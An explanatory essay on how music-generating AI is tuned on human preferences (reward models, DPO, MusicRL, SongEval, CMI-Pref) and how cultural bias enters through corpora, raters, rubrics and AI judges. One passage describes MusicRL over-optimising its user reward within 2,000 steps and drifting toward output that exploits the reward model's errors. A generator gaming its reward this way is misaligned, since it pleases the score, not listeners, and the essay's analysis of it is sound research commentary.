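# Whose preferences should a music-generating AI be aligned to? Cultural variation in taste and preference learning

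## How does a music generator learn from people's preferences?

A music generator is a model that produces audio from a text prompt ("a slow blues with harmonica"), and sometimes also from lyrics or a reference recording. Commercial services such as Suno and Udio use these models to make whole songs, with singing. The models get most of their ability by imitating existing recordings. Increasingly, developers add a second stage of training based on people's preferences. People listen to two clips made for the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of clip they chose. Researchers call this preference alignment or preference learning.

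The same method makes chatbots more helpful, but judgements about music are harder to check. Facts can settle whether a chatbot gave the right boiling point for water, but not whether one clip of dance music is better than another. Listeners' answers vary with where and when they grew up, the company they keep and their individual taste. Anyone who tunes a generator on human judgements therefore has to decide, at particular points in the training, whose judgements to collect and what to do when the judges disagree.

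### Learning from recordings

Training starts with recordings alone, in a stage called pretraining. Raw audio is bulky (a CD holds 44,100 numbers a second for each channel), so a separate network first compresses it. In one common design, this network turns the audio into a string of tokens, each an entry in a fixed codebook of sound patterns. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator from the Chinese company StepFun that uses 50 tokens a second from a codebook of 65,536, so a three-minute song becomes 9,000 tokens. The model learns to predict each token from the prompt and the tokens before it, much as a language model predicts the next word.

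A diffusion model trains on recordings with random noise added, learning to remove the noise until it can start from pure noise and produce music. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) explains that several 2026 systems use a language model to sketch the song and a diffusion model or a close relative to fill in the sound.

StepFun's corpus holds more than 100 million songs and over five million hours of audio. Playing it all without a break would take about 570 years.

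Pretraining teaches a music generator how probable each clip is for a given prompt, based roughly on how often similar music went with similar descriptions in the corpus. This objective doesn't distinguish music that people love from the rest of the corpus. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) criticizes next-token prediction for having no built-in knowledge of musicality, the field's term for overall musical appeal apart from sound quality and fit to the prompt. The paper also points out that a prompt like "upbeat workout music" suits both a retro guitar solo and a technopop beat. After pretraining, the corpus determines which of the two the model generates more often.

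### Pairs, scores and tuning

Preference learning has three steps. In the first, developers collect preference pairs. The generator makes two clips for one prompt, a rater listens to both, and the developers record which one the rater preferred. Raters may be ordinary users, paid crowdworkers or trained musicians. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method for language models, explains that developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two candidates than to write an ideal answer. This is even more true of music, since few listeners could compose the song they would like to hear.

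The second step turns the choices into a score. Developers train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a clip and outputs a single number. To connect numbers with choices they usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid c) = \frac{e^{r(A,c)}}{e^{r(A,c)} + e^{r(B,c)}}$$

Here *c* is the prompt and *r* is the score. Two clips with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 0.41 points means the higher-scoring clip wins 60% of the time, and a lead of 2.2 points means it wins 90%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding ten points to every clip would change nothing. A high score therefore means only that a clip tends to beat other clips for that prompt, not that the clip is good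 in itself.

The formula has no term for the person choosing. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard model assumes every rater has the same underlying preferences, and therefore that it does not matter who supplied which label.

In the third step the developers tune the generator. It produces clips, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the clips that score well. Without a brake the generator drifts towards sounds that exploit the reward model's mistakes and that no listener would enjoy. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the tuned generator's output distribution moves away from the original generator's. The best possible result under this trade has an exact form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work and build on:

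$$p_{\text{tuned}}(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, p_{\text{original}}(x \mid c)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

The tuned probability of a clip *x* is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β), and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β is the weight on the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the tuned generator closer to the original and reduces the influence of the reward.

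A small β turns a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the generator's output. Suppose the original generator produces clips A and B equally often, and raters choose A 60% of the time. With β at 1, the tuned generator also produces A 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β at 10, it produces A 51% of the time, barely more than before tuning. With β at 0.1, it produces A 98% of the time.

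The other factor in the formula, the original probability, limits what the reward can do. If the original generator could never produce a clip, no reward will make it do so. But a reward can offset rarity. With β at 0.1, a two-to-one preference among raters is enough to make a clip as likely as one that was originally a thousand times more common. Real training only approximates the formula, because the generator learns from the clips it happens to sample, and very rare music may never be sampled and scored.

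Developers widely use two shortcuts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula so that they can train the generator on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Best-of-N selection leaves the generator unchanged, but has it make N clips for each prompt and delivers the one with the highest score. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) tested best-of-N with two small generators and reports that the gains flattened out as N grew and that listeners still preferred the real recordings.

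### MusicRL, the first large case

Google DeepMind's MusicRL was the first text-to-music model to learn from human feedback at scale. Cideron and colleagues built it by tuning MusicLM, a generator Google had introduced a year earlier, with three separate rewards.

Two of these had little to do with anyone's taste. They measured fit to the prompt with MuLan, a network that places texts and audio clips in a common space, and used the closeness of prompt and clip in that space as the reward. They measured sound quality with a network trained to predict the score from 1 to 5 that listeners would give a clip. Three raters scored each training clip and were told to judge only the acoustics, so that musicality would not affect the scores.

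The third reward came from users. Google had put MusicLM on AI Test Kitchen, a public website for trying its experimental models. A user typed a prompt, received two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to one of them. The site did not tell users what to judge, because the team wanted their overall subjective taste and thought that guidance would steer them towards particular attributes. After discarding choices by people who had not played both clips, the team had 300,000 preference pairs.

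The researchers trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on 285,000 of the pairs and tested it on the other 15,000. It predicted 60% of those held-out choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. A reward model trained from scratch did no better than chance, so they had to build theirs from MusicLM. They then judged 156 comparisons themselves and agreed with the users in 60% of cases. Earlier research on text summaries had put agreement between judges at 73 to 77%.

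Cideron and colleagues take the low agreement as evidence of how subjective musical judgement is. That may be right, although 156 comparisons leave a margin of error of about eight points either way, and the figure is consistent with two different situations. Listeners may share a taste but usually find the two clips so close that their choices are nearly random, or they may have firm preferences that conflict with one another. A developer who collects only one choice per pair can't tell which is the case. More data helps in the first situation, but in the second the developer needs to know who is listening.

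People and the model both reached 60%, but that doesn't make it a ceiling. If every pair split listeners 72 to 28, two listeners picked at random would agree about 60% of the time, but a model that always chose the majority's favorite would be right 72% of the time.

The team tuned three versions. MusicRL-R used the rewards for prompt fit and sound quality, MusicRL-U used the reward from users, and MusicRL-RU used the first two rewards and then the user reward. The last stage had to be short because the generator began to over-optimise the user reward in fewer than 2,000 training steps. When the team let training continue, the music's fit to the prompt fell sharply.

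To compare the versions, the team wrote 101 prompts and selected raters who had listened to varied musical styles for more than six years and were fluent in written English. Three raters judged each pair of clips, scoring each clip from 1 to 5 based on prompt fit, sound quality and overall appeal. Excluding ties, they preferred MusicRL-R to the original MusicLM 83% of the time, MusicRL-U 74% of the time and MusicRL-RU 87% of the time. They also preferred the combined version, MusicRL-RU, to MusicRL-R 66% of the time and to MusicRL-U 62% of the time.

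So tuning worked, at least for these judges. But the version trained on 300,000 user choices got the same average rating as MusicRL-R, which used none of them (3.54 for both, against 3.07 for MusicLM). The rating criteria may partly explain the tie, since MusicRL-R had been trained on two of the three things raters had to consider.

The team also examined what users based their choices on. Users preferred the clip that MuLan rated closer to the prompt 51.6% of the time, barely better than chance, and the clip with the higher predicted sound quality 53.3% of the time. Hiding the prompt from the reward model made little difference to its accuracy, but cutting the audio to three to five seconds lowered it from 60% to 56%. Users seem to have responded to something that takes time to unfold and that neither automatic score captures. The team calls this musicality, which is reasonable if the word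 is taken to mean whatever the two scores miss. That may include good melody, a favourite genre, or a beat that suited the user's mood that evening.

They also warn of a "population gap" between the people who supply judgements and the people who use the system. Companies often hire raters through services with a global workforce, in countries where the product isn't offered, so cultural differences in musical preference affect the training signal. The raters' motives differ too. Users play with a generator because they are curious, whereas paid raters need instructions, which introduce their own biases. Collecting choices from actual users was partly an attempt to close the gap.

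Users of AI Test Kitchen supplied the preferences, but selected raters judged the result, which Cideron and colleagues list as a limitation. The win rates measure how well the tuned generator pleased experienced listeners who read English fluently. Whether the users noticed an improvement is unknown. Those users were also hardly representative of the world's listeners, since they had sought out an experimental Google website, and the team does not break them down by country, age or musical background.

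### From 2024 to 2026

Preference learning has since become common. Modrzejewski and colleagues list 25 song generators first released in 2025 and 2026, of which 11 report a preference or reinforcement stage. They also warn that such tuning can make a generator's output less diverse, which is expected when β is small.

The source and number of judgements have changed more than the mathematics. MusicRL used judgements from a crowd, while Feng and colleagues used music annotation experts. They took about 500 prompts, made four variants of each and generated four candidates for every variant. The experts ranked the candidates, and the team kept the pair with the widest gap in each group of four. That gave about 2,000 preference pairs for DPO, less than a hundredth of MusicRL's number, so each expert judgement had a large influence on the tuning of a model trained on over five million hours of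 music.

For Alibaba's music generator WanSong, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report*, collected human preferences separately for musicality, lyric accuracy and fit to the prompt, and trained a reward model on each. They then tuned the generator in two passes. The first used DPO, which they say does more for a song's overall structure. The second optimised the rewards directly, which refines detail but leaves more room for the generator to exploit a reward model's errors.

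The word "preference" now also covers data in which no one expresses a liking. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Hallucination-Free Music*, wanted a generator that sings the lyrics it receives. They had people check 360 generated songs for errors and used the results to set rules. Software then transcribed the singing, counted wrong speech sounds and labelled the more accurate song in each pair "preferred". *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) likewise builds its training data from automatic scores for prompt fit, audio quality and consistency, on the ground that these are cheaper than human annotation and easier to scale. Automatic scoring is sensible for lyrics, since a word is either there or missing. But automatic scores for appeal are usually derived from an earlier group of raters, so they reproduce that group's taste. Herremans and Roy (2025), in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human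 Preferences*, find that current systems mostly reflect Western musical traditions, and list bias in rater demographics among the practical problems for developers.

### What a rater reports: heard, felt and liked

A trophy on a clip doesn't show why the user put it there. People judging music may be reporting what they hear in it (this sounds mournful, the singer is flat), what they feel while it plays (this makes me sad), or whether they like it. These three judgments diverge more often than one might expect.

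Psychologists have studied the gap between the first two extensively, calling them perceived and felt emotion. *Locus of emotion influences psychophysiological reactions to music* describes four possible relations between them, proposed by Alf Gabrielsson: the listener feels what the music expresses, the listener feels the opposite, the two have no systematic relation, or they have no relation at all. Schubert (2013), in *Emotion felt by the listener and expressed by the music*, tabulated 16 comparisons published between 2003 and 2012. Listeners often rated the emotion they felt the same as or lower than the emotion the music expressed, so happy music, for example, sounded happier than it made them feel. The gap was smaller for music they had chosen themselves or already liked.

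The emotion people hear in sad music can differ from the emotion they feel, in kind as well as in strength. In *Sad music induces pleasant emotion*, listeners felt less tragic emotion than they heard in sad pieces, and more romantic and light-hearted emotion. Liking is separate from both. *The Emotion-to-Music Mapping Atlas (EMMA)*, which presents a database of emotionally evocative excerpts, notes in discussing how to word ratings that people can enjoy music they hear as fearful or sad.

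Which clip a rater prefers can depend on the question asked. One of MusicRL's evaluation prompts asks for a sad pop melody with piano and strings. Suppose clip A is more mournful and clip B more pleasant. A rater asked which clip fits the prompt will pick A. Asked which clip to play again, the same rater may well pick B, and asked which was more moving, might choose either. MusicRL's users answered whichever of these questions they happened to have in mind. The raters who marked sound quality judged what they heard. The selected raters at the end gave a single mark for prompt fit, sound quality and appeal, which combined hearing with liking. All of these judgements become numbers of the same form, with no record of which question the rater answered.

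The distinction also affects what we can conclude from studies of culture. Researchers have mostly asked people which emotion a piece expresses. *The Emotion-to-Music Mapping Atlas (EMMA)* cites a finding that 75% of the relevant studies with rated excerpts used perceived emotion. Listeners in two countries who agree that a song sounds sad may still prefer different clips.

### The listener's culture and the music's culture

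"Cultural difference" can refer to the listener or to the music being judged, and discussions of training data easily confuse the two. Suppose one listener grew up in Istanbul hearing Turkish makam, and another grew up in Berlin hearing German pop. Makam is the system of melodic modes in Turkish classical music. Each mode has its own scale, often with intervals that a piano cannot play, and its own customary paths for the melody. If each listener judges preference pairs of both kinds of music, there are four combinations of listener and music.

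The Istanbul listener judging makam has learned its regularities through enculturation, the learning that comes without lessons from growing up with a musical system or hearing it often. This listener is likely to notice if one of two clips has an interval bent the wrong way.

*Expectations in culturally unfamiliar music* describes how listeners tend to hear an unfamiliar scale as an odd version of their own, and so can miss a change in a note that matters. A listener in Berlin who doesn't know makam may not notice if a generator nudges it towards piano tuning. They might judge the result no worse, and might even prefer it.

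But outsiders can still hear much of what is in the music. *Western listeners detect boundary hierarchy in Indian music* describes an experiment by Mungan and colleagues in which Turkish musicians, Turkish non-musicians and Western listeners marked where Turkish pieces divide into segments. The groups agreed extensively, which the researchers attributed to surface features such as pitch, melodic contour and gaps in time. According to *Cross-Cultural Biases of Emotion Perception in Music*, listeners also recognise some emotional cues, such as tempo and loudness, similarly across cultures, while others, such as particular scales, belong to one tradition. The Berlin listener's choice between two makam clips therefore contains information about pacing and phrasing, but much less about whether the intonation is right.

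The Berlin listener is the insider for German pop. The Istanbul listener is only weakly an outsider, because people in Istanbul also hear pop with Western scales and song forms, and the lyrics may be the most foreign part. The Berlin listener is therefore more of an outsider to makam than the Istanbul listener is to German pop. Where listeners live also doesn't determine whether they are insiders, since Berlin has a large Turkish community and many people in Istanbul seldom listen to makam.

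In *A Cross-Cultural Analysis of the Influence of Timbre on Affect Perception*, Chinese and Western listeners rated melodies from both traditions. Western listeners rated happy music from both traditions and angry Chinese music as more tense than Chinese listeners did, but Chinese listeners rated sad Chinese music as more tense. Predicting a rating would therefore require knowing both the listener and the music. The listeners were judging emotion in the music, so their ratings don't show which melodies either group liked.

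MusicRL's reward model took in the prompt and the audio, but no information about the person choosing between the clips. A network can learn to tell makam from pop from those inputs, but it can't tell the Istanbul listener from the Berlin listener. If the two listeners choose opposite clips from the same makam pair, their choices count as conflicting evidence about a single difference in score. The closest MusicRL's evaluation came to makam was one prompt for a Middle Eastern tune with percussion and flutes.

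## Whose music and whose judgements shape today's systems?

A music generator can learn makam from recordings in its training corpus and from the choices of raters who know how makam should sound. Developers increasingly use ratings from another AI model as well. Research datasets are open enough to check whose music and judgements they contain. For commercial services, the evidence is mostly indirect and comes from studying the songs they produce.

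### The recordings

In *Missing Melodies*, Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2024) examined 152 papers that introduced music datasets for AI research, with over a million hours of audio in total. They sorted the music by genre and region wherever the papers or files gave that information. About 86% of the hours came from the global North, in which they include East Asia, and 14.6% from the global South.

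| Region | Hours | Share of hours | Population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 6,128 | 53.4% | 0.75 |
| East Asia | 2,818 | 24.5% | 1.66 |
| America, except Latin America | 922 | 8.0% | 0.58 |
| South Asia | 589 | 5.1% | 2.07 |
| Middle East | 570 | 5.0% | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 333 | 2.9% | 0.66 |
| Central Asia | 57 | 0.5% | 0.08 |
| Oceania | 42 | 0.4% | 0.05 |
| Africa | 28 | 0.2% | 1.22 |

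African music makes up little more than 24 hours of audio. The American share is also surprisingly small, given how much of the world listens to American pop. Mehta and colleagues explain that researchers often choose European classical music because it is free of copyright.

The global South's share is small, but its exact size is uncertain. The regional hours add up to only about 11,500, roughly 1% of the million hours in the survey, and they put the global South at 14.1%, slightly below the headline figure. *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (Kader and Karmaker, 2025) cites a much lower figure of 5.7% from related work by Mehta's group, which covers the same number of dataset papers and the same regions.

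A bigger limitation is that companies don't necessarily train on research datasets. StepFun's corpus of five million hours is several times larger than everything in the survey, and may contain much more African music. To learn about commercial generators, one has to examine what they produce.

*Bias Beyond Borders* (Solak, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) compares AI-generated songs with real music, using a dataset called GlobalDISCO. The researchers chose about 9,300 artists from 79 countries, capping the number per country so that the United States and Britain wouldn't dominate. They compiled a profile of each artist from Wikipedia and the music database MusicBrainz, then used Google's Gemini model to turn it into a short description of the style and a set of new lyrics. The description for one Turkish band listed Turkish folk music, Sufi music, arabesque and Anatolian rock, with male vocals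 and satirical lyrics. The researchers gave these prompts to four commercial generators (2025 versions of Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion) and got 73,000 songs in 147 languages. They compared these with 93,000 real tracks by the same artists.

To compare the two sets, they used pretrained networks that turn each track into a list of numbers summarising its sound. Tracks that sound alike tend to get similar numbers. The real tracks from a region form one cloud of points, and the generated tracks form another. The team measured the distance between the clouds with three networks and two formulas. A small distance means that the generated songs, taken together, resemble the real ones.

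Averaged over these measurements, the distance was smallest for Northern America and largest for Sub-Saharan Africa. With one network and formula, Suno's songs had a distance of 6.6 for Northern America, 12.4 for Sub-Saharan Africa and 14.9 for Southern Asia. Udio's distances were smaller, at 5.8, 9.6 and 7.2. The average distances for European regions were only slightly larger than for Northern America. Eastern Asia had the tenth-smallest distance of 13 regions, even though East Asian music makes up a quarter of the regional hours in *Missing Melodies*. Either commercial corpora have a different regional balance from research datasets, or the distance depends on more than the number of hours.

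Among local genres, K-pop and southern hip hop, which have global audiences and plenty of audio online, scored almost as well as mainstream styles. Soukous, a Central African dance music, scored poorly, but so did Australian pub rock, so coming from a wealthy country doesn't guarantee a genre a good score. In five of the six worst-scoring genres, Mureka's songs measured closer to real pop and rock than to real examples of the genre in the prompt. Suno's opera and ghazals (sung poems, often in Urdu) were closer to pop than to real opera and ghazals.

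Some of the regional gap may come from the test itself. Gemini wrote the lyrics, and clumsy lyrics in a language it handles less well could make a song less typical, however well the music generator performed. The networks used for measurement also have gaps in their training data. Mehta and colleagues examined the training clips of two widely used ones, including one from the PANNs family, which Solak's team also used. In that network's training set, 68% of clips contain guitar, piano or drums, while sitar, tabla, accordion and bagpipes together appear in under 3%. A network trained on few tabla recordings may not distinguish good tabla playing from bad. Still, the broad pattern held across all three networks.

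A track's resemblance to other music is also different from its appeal. Solak and colleagues had listeners confirm that certain generated tracks sounded closer to a mainstream song than to the original artist. But the team had picked those tracks as examples, and they didn't ask listeners which version they enjoyed. Some soukous fans might like versions that sound more like pop.

Raters can't easily make up for gaps in the recordings, because they can only choose between clips that a generator makes. If both clips for a soukous prompt sound like international pop with a Congolese guitar added, a listener from Kinshasa can pick the better pop song but can't choose soukous. Kader and Karmaker raise this problem with preference datasets in general, since developers build them from the output of generators that often fail with less common genres.

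### The raters

Research on scoring generated music repeatedly uses a few collections of human judgements. SongEval consists of ratings of whole songs. CMI-Pref, AIME, MusicPrefs and Music Arena consist of preference pairs. Music Arena collects its pairs on a public website where people type a prompt and compare two anonymous results. Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics produces a set of automatic scores and was trained on human ratings of speech, music and other sounds. The figures in the table come from *SongEval* (Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2025), *CMI-RewardBench*, and Kader and Karmaker's survey.

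| Dataset | Size | Judges | Languages and genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| SongEval | 2,399 songs (140 hours) | 16 musically trained annotators, four per song; paper omits nationality, age and gender | Mandarin and English; nine genres |
| CMI-Pref | 4,027 pairs | 31 annotators, whom the paper calls experts; it omits nationality, age and details of training | Prompts mostly in English; pop, electronic, rock, jazz, classical, ambient, folk and orchestral |
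| AIME | 15,600 pairs | Human listeners | No lyrics; 500 prompts made by combining labels |
| MusicPrefs | 2,520 pairs | Crowdsourced raters | No lyrics; text prompts |
| Music Arena | 2,800 comparisons up to December 2025 | Users of the website | Users' own prompts; instrumental and vocal music |
| Audiobox Aesthetics | 97,000 clips of speech, music and sound | Human annotators | English in the portion that Yao and colleagues describe |

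SongEval has had a large influence, though its ratings come from only 16 annotators. An outside company recruited them for their musical background or listening experience, trained them on the criteria, and paid five dollars a song. They rated each song from 1 to 5 on coherence, memorability, natural breathing and phrasing in the vocals, clarity of structure, and overall musicality. Yao and colleagues wanted the ratings to approximate a consensus of expert musicians, and say they were not measuring personal taste.

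The songs themselves limit what that consensus can cover. Yao's team had ChatGPT write lyrics and prompts for nine genres, one of which was "world music". The 228 songs under that label have to represent most of the world's musical traditions, yet all of them are in Mandarin or English. The criterion for structure is how clearly a listener can recognise sections such as verse, chorus and bridge, although an unusual form can also score well if its divisions are clear. A qawwali, a Sufi devotional song that may build for 20 minutes through repetition and improvisation, fits this criterion awkwardly.

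*The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict expert ratings of generated songs, for which the organisers supplied SongEval as training data. More than 70 teams registered. The organisers suggest that the resulting models could serve as reward functions for tuning generators. If developers do this, the opinions of SongEval's 16 raters will influence the music generated for people who may not know the dataset exists.

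This may matter less than it seems if the 16 annotators hear music much as everyone else does, and there is some evidence that they do. *CMI-RewardBench* tested a range of automatic scorers on choices made by Music Arena's users. The scorer trained on SongEval did best, picking the user's favourite in 73.9% of pairs, against 64 to 68% for Audiobox's three best scores. So trained annotators' preferences have a good deal in common with the public's, at least among people who visit a website for comparing music generators.

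But the test leaves out many of the cases where taste might diverge. The researchers kept 1,340 of the 2,800 comparisons, removing failed generations and every case where the user called it a tie or said both clips were bad. This is a sensible way to get clean pairs, but it would also remove important feedback from someone who asked for gamelan, got two clips of vaguely Asian film music and answered "both bad". How often this happens is unknown.

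When annotators judged all 500 CMI-Pref test pairs a second time, they matched the original musicality label in 75.2% of cases. Because guessing would give 50%, this is about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. It is much higher than the 60% in MusicRL, but CMI-Pref's annotators had an easier task. MusicRL's clips all came from versions of one generator, whereas CMI-Pref mixes the output of 23, from early research models to Suno's version 5. Anyone can hear that a garbled clip is worse than a polished one, so a panel can agree on many such pairs without sharing a taste in music.

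### The rubric

CMI-Pref's annotators also had instructions, which MusicRL's users did not. For each pair they answered two questions. The first was which clip followed the prompt better. The second, on musicality, was which clip sounded more like a "finished, natural, and professional" piece of music, regardless of the prompt. The instructions named melodic memorability, structural progression, rhythmic stability and clean production as the main criteria, and a glossary listed signs of good and bad music:

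| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Melody | Distinctive and easy to remember | "Wandering", unoriginal or too repetitive |
| Structure | Holds together and builds | Breaks off suddenly or loops at random |
| Rhythm | "Steady", with a groove | "Off-beat", "unstable" or disordered |
| Audio quality | Clear sound and a well-balanced mix | Distortion, muddiness or harshness |
| Vocals | Natural singing with clear words | Slurred or robotic singing, audible glitches |

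This is a reasonable list of things that go wrong in generated music. Generators do lose the beat, slur words and produce harsh noise by mistake, and raters who know what to listen for will label such errors more consistently. But most of these are also things that some musicians do on purpose. Reggae guitarists play off the beat, punk bands want distortion, and makers of the Zimbabwean mbira fix shells or bottle tops to the instrument so that the notes buzz. Much dance and trance music depends on repetition, and many pop singers choose to sound robotic.

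The rubric might penalise the alap, the slow opening of a North Indian raga performance, in which the soloist explores the mode without a regular beat. Suppose a generator makes two clips for a prompt that asks for an alap. One keeps the free timing, and the other slips into a gentle pulse. A rater who follows the glossary will hear the second as "steady" and may well find the first "wandering" or "unstable", so the second wins on musicality even though it is less faithful to the prompt. After many such pairs, the reward model gives higher scores to music with a pulse, and tuning makes the generator add a pulse more often, even when the prompt asks for an alap. This can happen even if no rater dislikes Indian music.

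This is an inference from the wording, and no experiment has tested it. The effect could be softened by CMI-Pref's separate question about the prompt, since the free-timed clip could still win on that score. *CMI-RewardBench* also averaged the two scores when it used its reward model to select clips, so a high score on one could offset a low score on the other. But annotators gave the same answer to both questions 82% of the time.

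The paper also suggests that a prompt for "lo-fi" music could lead an annotator to accept poor sound as a stylistic choice, even when rating musicality. To see whether prompts mattered, the researchers trained one reward model with the prompts and one without them. Including the prompts raised accuracy on musicality from 70.2% to 75.6%, but almost all of that gain came from prompts that included a reference recording. With only a text description, accuracy improved by 1.6 points on 125 pairs, too little to distinguish from chance. A written genre label therefore seems to have little effect on the model's musicality judgements.

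Another concern is that listeners played half of all clips in CMI-Pref for 13.5 seconds or less, while the median clip lasted 30 seconds. That is plenty of time to notice distortion or a catchy hook, but an alap, the slow opening of a raga performance, has barely begun by then.

The paper reports that the finished reward model tends to give classical, jazz and pop higher musicality scores than electronic and experimental music, and that its scores for fit to the prompt are more reliable in English than in languages with less data. A rubric that favoured conventional polish could explain the genre difference, but generators may simply be worse at experimental music. The paper also reports that the model predicts choices within the lower-scoring genres almost as well as elsewhere. This suggests that it agrees with these 31 annotators about as well in those genres, but it doesn't show whether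 people who love experimental music would have chosen differently.

Rubrics reflect who writes them as well as who applies them. Mehta and colleagues reviewed 244 papers on music generation and noted where each first author worked. East Asian institutions accounted for 84, American ones for 75 and European ones for 70. Two first authors worked in South Asia and none in Africa. Researchers in London or Beijing may know a lot about raga or mbira music, but a field with this distribution has few people likely to question a rubric that uses "wandering" as a criticism of a melody.

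### Machine judges

Human listening is slow and costs money, so researchers have begun to use AI models as judges instead. Alongside its 4,027 human-labelled pairs, *CMI-RewardBench* introduced CMI-Pref-Pseudo, a set of 110,000 pairs labelled only by Qwen3-Omni, an audio-language model from Alibaba that takes in recordings and text and answers in words. The researchers told the model to act as an experienced critic who knows composition, gave it the prompt and the two clips, and asked which clip was better on musicality and on following the prompt. They also told it to consider the stability and creativity of the rhythm, among other things, and to take off points for each failure.

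The order of the clips affected the model's answers, as it does people's to some degree. The clip labelled A won 52% of the musicality comparisons when it came first and 59% when it came second. The team therefore ran nearly 130,000 comparisons in both orders and kept the pairs where the model picked the same clip each time. This removes answers that depend on order, but it can't remove a consistent preference, such as always favouring a Western drum kit.

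Machine labels outnumber human ones here by 27 to one, but they affect the final reward model less than that ratio suggests. The team trained the model first on the machine labels and then on the human ones. After the first stage, it matched Qwen3-Omni's musicality judgements in 80.6% of test pairs. After the second, that figure fell to 63.7%, while accuracy on the human choices rose from about 71% to 78%. Training on human labels alone gave 75%, so the machine labels added about three points, and the human labels overrode much of what the model had learned in the first stage.

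That correction can only reach music that the human annotators heard. A few thousand human-labelled pairs, mostly from English prompts, will do a lot to correct how the model rates pop and jazz. But if a tradition appears in the 110,000 machine-labelled pairs and hardly at all in the human ones, the machine labels could still determine how the model rates it. Nobody has measured whether this happens, but if it does, human oversight is weakest for the least familiar music.

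A language model used to judge music may favour Western artists and countries. Kruspe (2025), in *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT-4 and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, for the top 100 singers, bands, composers and so on, with their countries of origin. Western artists, especially Americans, dominated the lists, and artists from Asia and Africa almost never appeared. Kruspe also asked the models to rate each country's music numerically on qualities such as agreeableness, creativity, complexity, global influence and tradition. Western countries scored higher on nearly every quality. The exception was tradition, where India, for example, did better. Asking in Chinese did not noticeably improve China's results.

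American music has had enormous global influence, so a model would be right to rate its influence highly. No such fact supports the lower ratings for the agreeableness or complexity of African and Asian music. Kruspe suspects that the balance of the training text caused this bias, and worries that the bias could pass unnoticed into systems that recommend music or write about it. The study is limited as evidence about preference labels, because both models are now old and answered from text without hearing any music. A model that has absorbed the opinion that a country's music is simple could still judge two recordings of it fairly.

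A recent study of K-pop addresses judgements of sound more directly. In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had six audio-language models compare 373 songs by 14 girl groups. The models compared songs only within a group, in both orders and five times over. The team turned the results into a ranking for each model and measured how far the rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order).

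The best-matched pair of models reached 0.53, and several pairs were near zero. Two versions of Qwen3-Omni, one that answers directly and one that reasons first, scored −0.09, so one version's ranking would be practically useless for predicting the other's. "Hold On Tight", by the group aespa, came second in one model's ranking and last in two others. Models given the music videos without sound agreed with one another much more.

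Machine labels may still be useful. Songs by a single K-pop group are all professional recordings in similar styles, so the differences are subtle, and human fans argue about them too. Scarce data can't easily explain the disagreement, since K-pop is one of the regional genres that commercial generators imitate best. Wang and colleagues collected no human judgements, so we can't tell how much better people would have done or which model came closest to them. Labelling is easier in CMI-Pref-Pseudo, which often pairs a weak generator with a strong one. But once generators are good enough that every clip sounds professional, the remaining choices will look more like the K-pop test. The developer's choice of judge, or even of a setting on the same judge, could then decide which songs count as good.

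Kader and Karmaker report that smaller scoring models favour tracks with a "punchy kick" or a synthesiser, and that the models' scores often don't match datasets of human preferences.

### What developers disclose

The papers on Google's MusicRL, StepFun's generator and Alibaba's WanSong describe what kind of judgements went into their preference data. They are less useful for finding out whether any of the judges grew up with ghazals, for example. Outsiders also can't run MusicRL's reward model on their own music, because the system remains closed-source, according to *CMI-RewardBench*.

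Solak and colleagues had to study Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion from the outside, describing all four as commercial black boxes that take a style and lyrics and return a song. Kader and Karmaker cite a 2025 review that found that few music generators disclose their training data or methods. Mehta and colleagues want developers to state which genres they used for training and evaluation, warn users when a genre is poorly represented, and decline prompts for genres the model has never learned.

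Information about raters belongs on that list too, because the remedy depends on the cause. Suppose an outsider finds that a service's ghazals sound like pop. The corpus may have held few ghazals, in which case the company needs more recordings. But it may have held plenty, and tuning may have moved the generator away from them because raters, or an automated substitute for raters, preferred catchier clips. More recordings would then help little as long as the company kept using the same judges.

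## How much does musical response differ between and within cultures?

Replacing the people who judge a generator's clips changes its music only if the new judges would choose different clips. Psychologists have compared listeners across cultures for decades, but have seldom asked them to choose between two pieces of music. Some studies measured what listeners hear, others what they feel, and others what they like, and the results differ among the three.

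### Hearing rhythm

*Commonality and variation in mental representations of music* (Jacoby, Polak and colleagues, 2024) measured how 39 groups of people in 15 countries hear simple rhythms. Each participant tapped along to three clicks repeating in a two-second cycle, with random gaps between them. The computer then played these taps back as the next rhythm to copy, for five rounds. As in the game of telephone, the errors build up toward what the listener expects, so the last round gives a good idea of which rhythms that person treats as standard.

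Every group drifted towards rhythms whose gaps form simple whole-number ratios, such as 1:1:1 (evenly spaced) or 1:1:2, but the groups favoured different ratios. The 3:3:2 pattern, found in much African and Afro-diasporic music, was strongest among dancers from Sagele, a village in Mali, and appeared in 46% of the excerpts recorded from their repertoire. Traditional musicians in Turkey, Bulgaria and Botswana leaned towards 2:2:3, which is common in their own music. Drummers in Mali had a category at the more complicated ratio 7:2:3, which they recognised as the rhythm of Maraka, a popular local dance piece. This category was much weaker in groups outside Mali.

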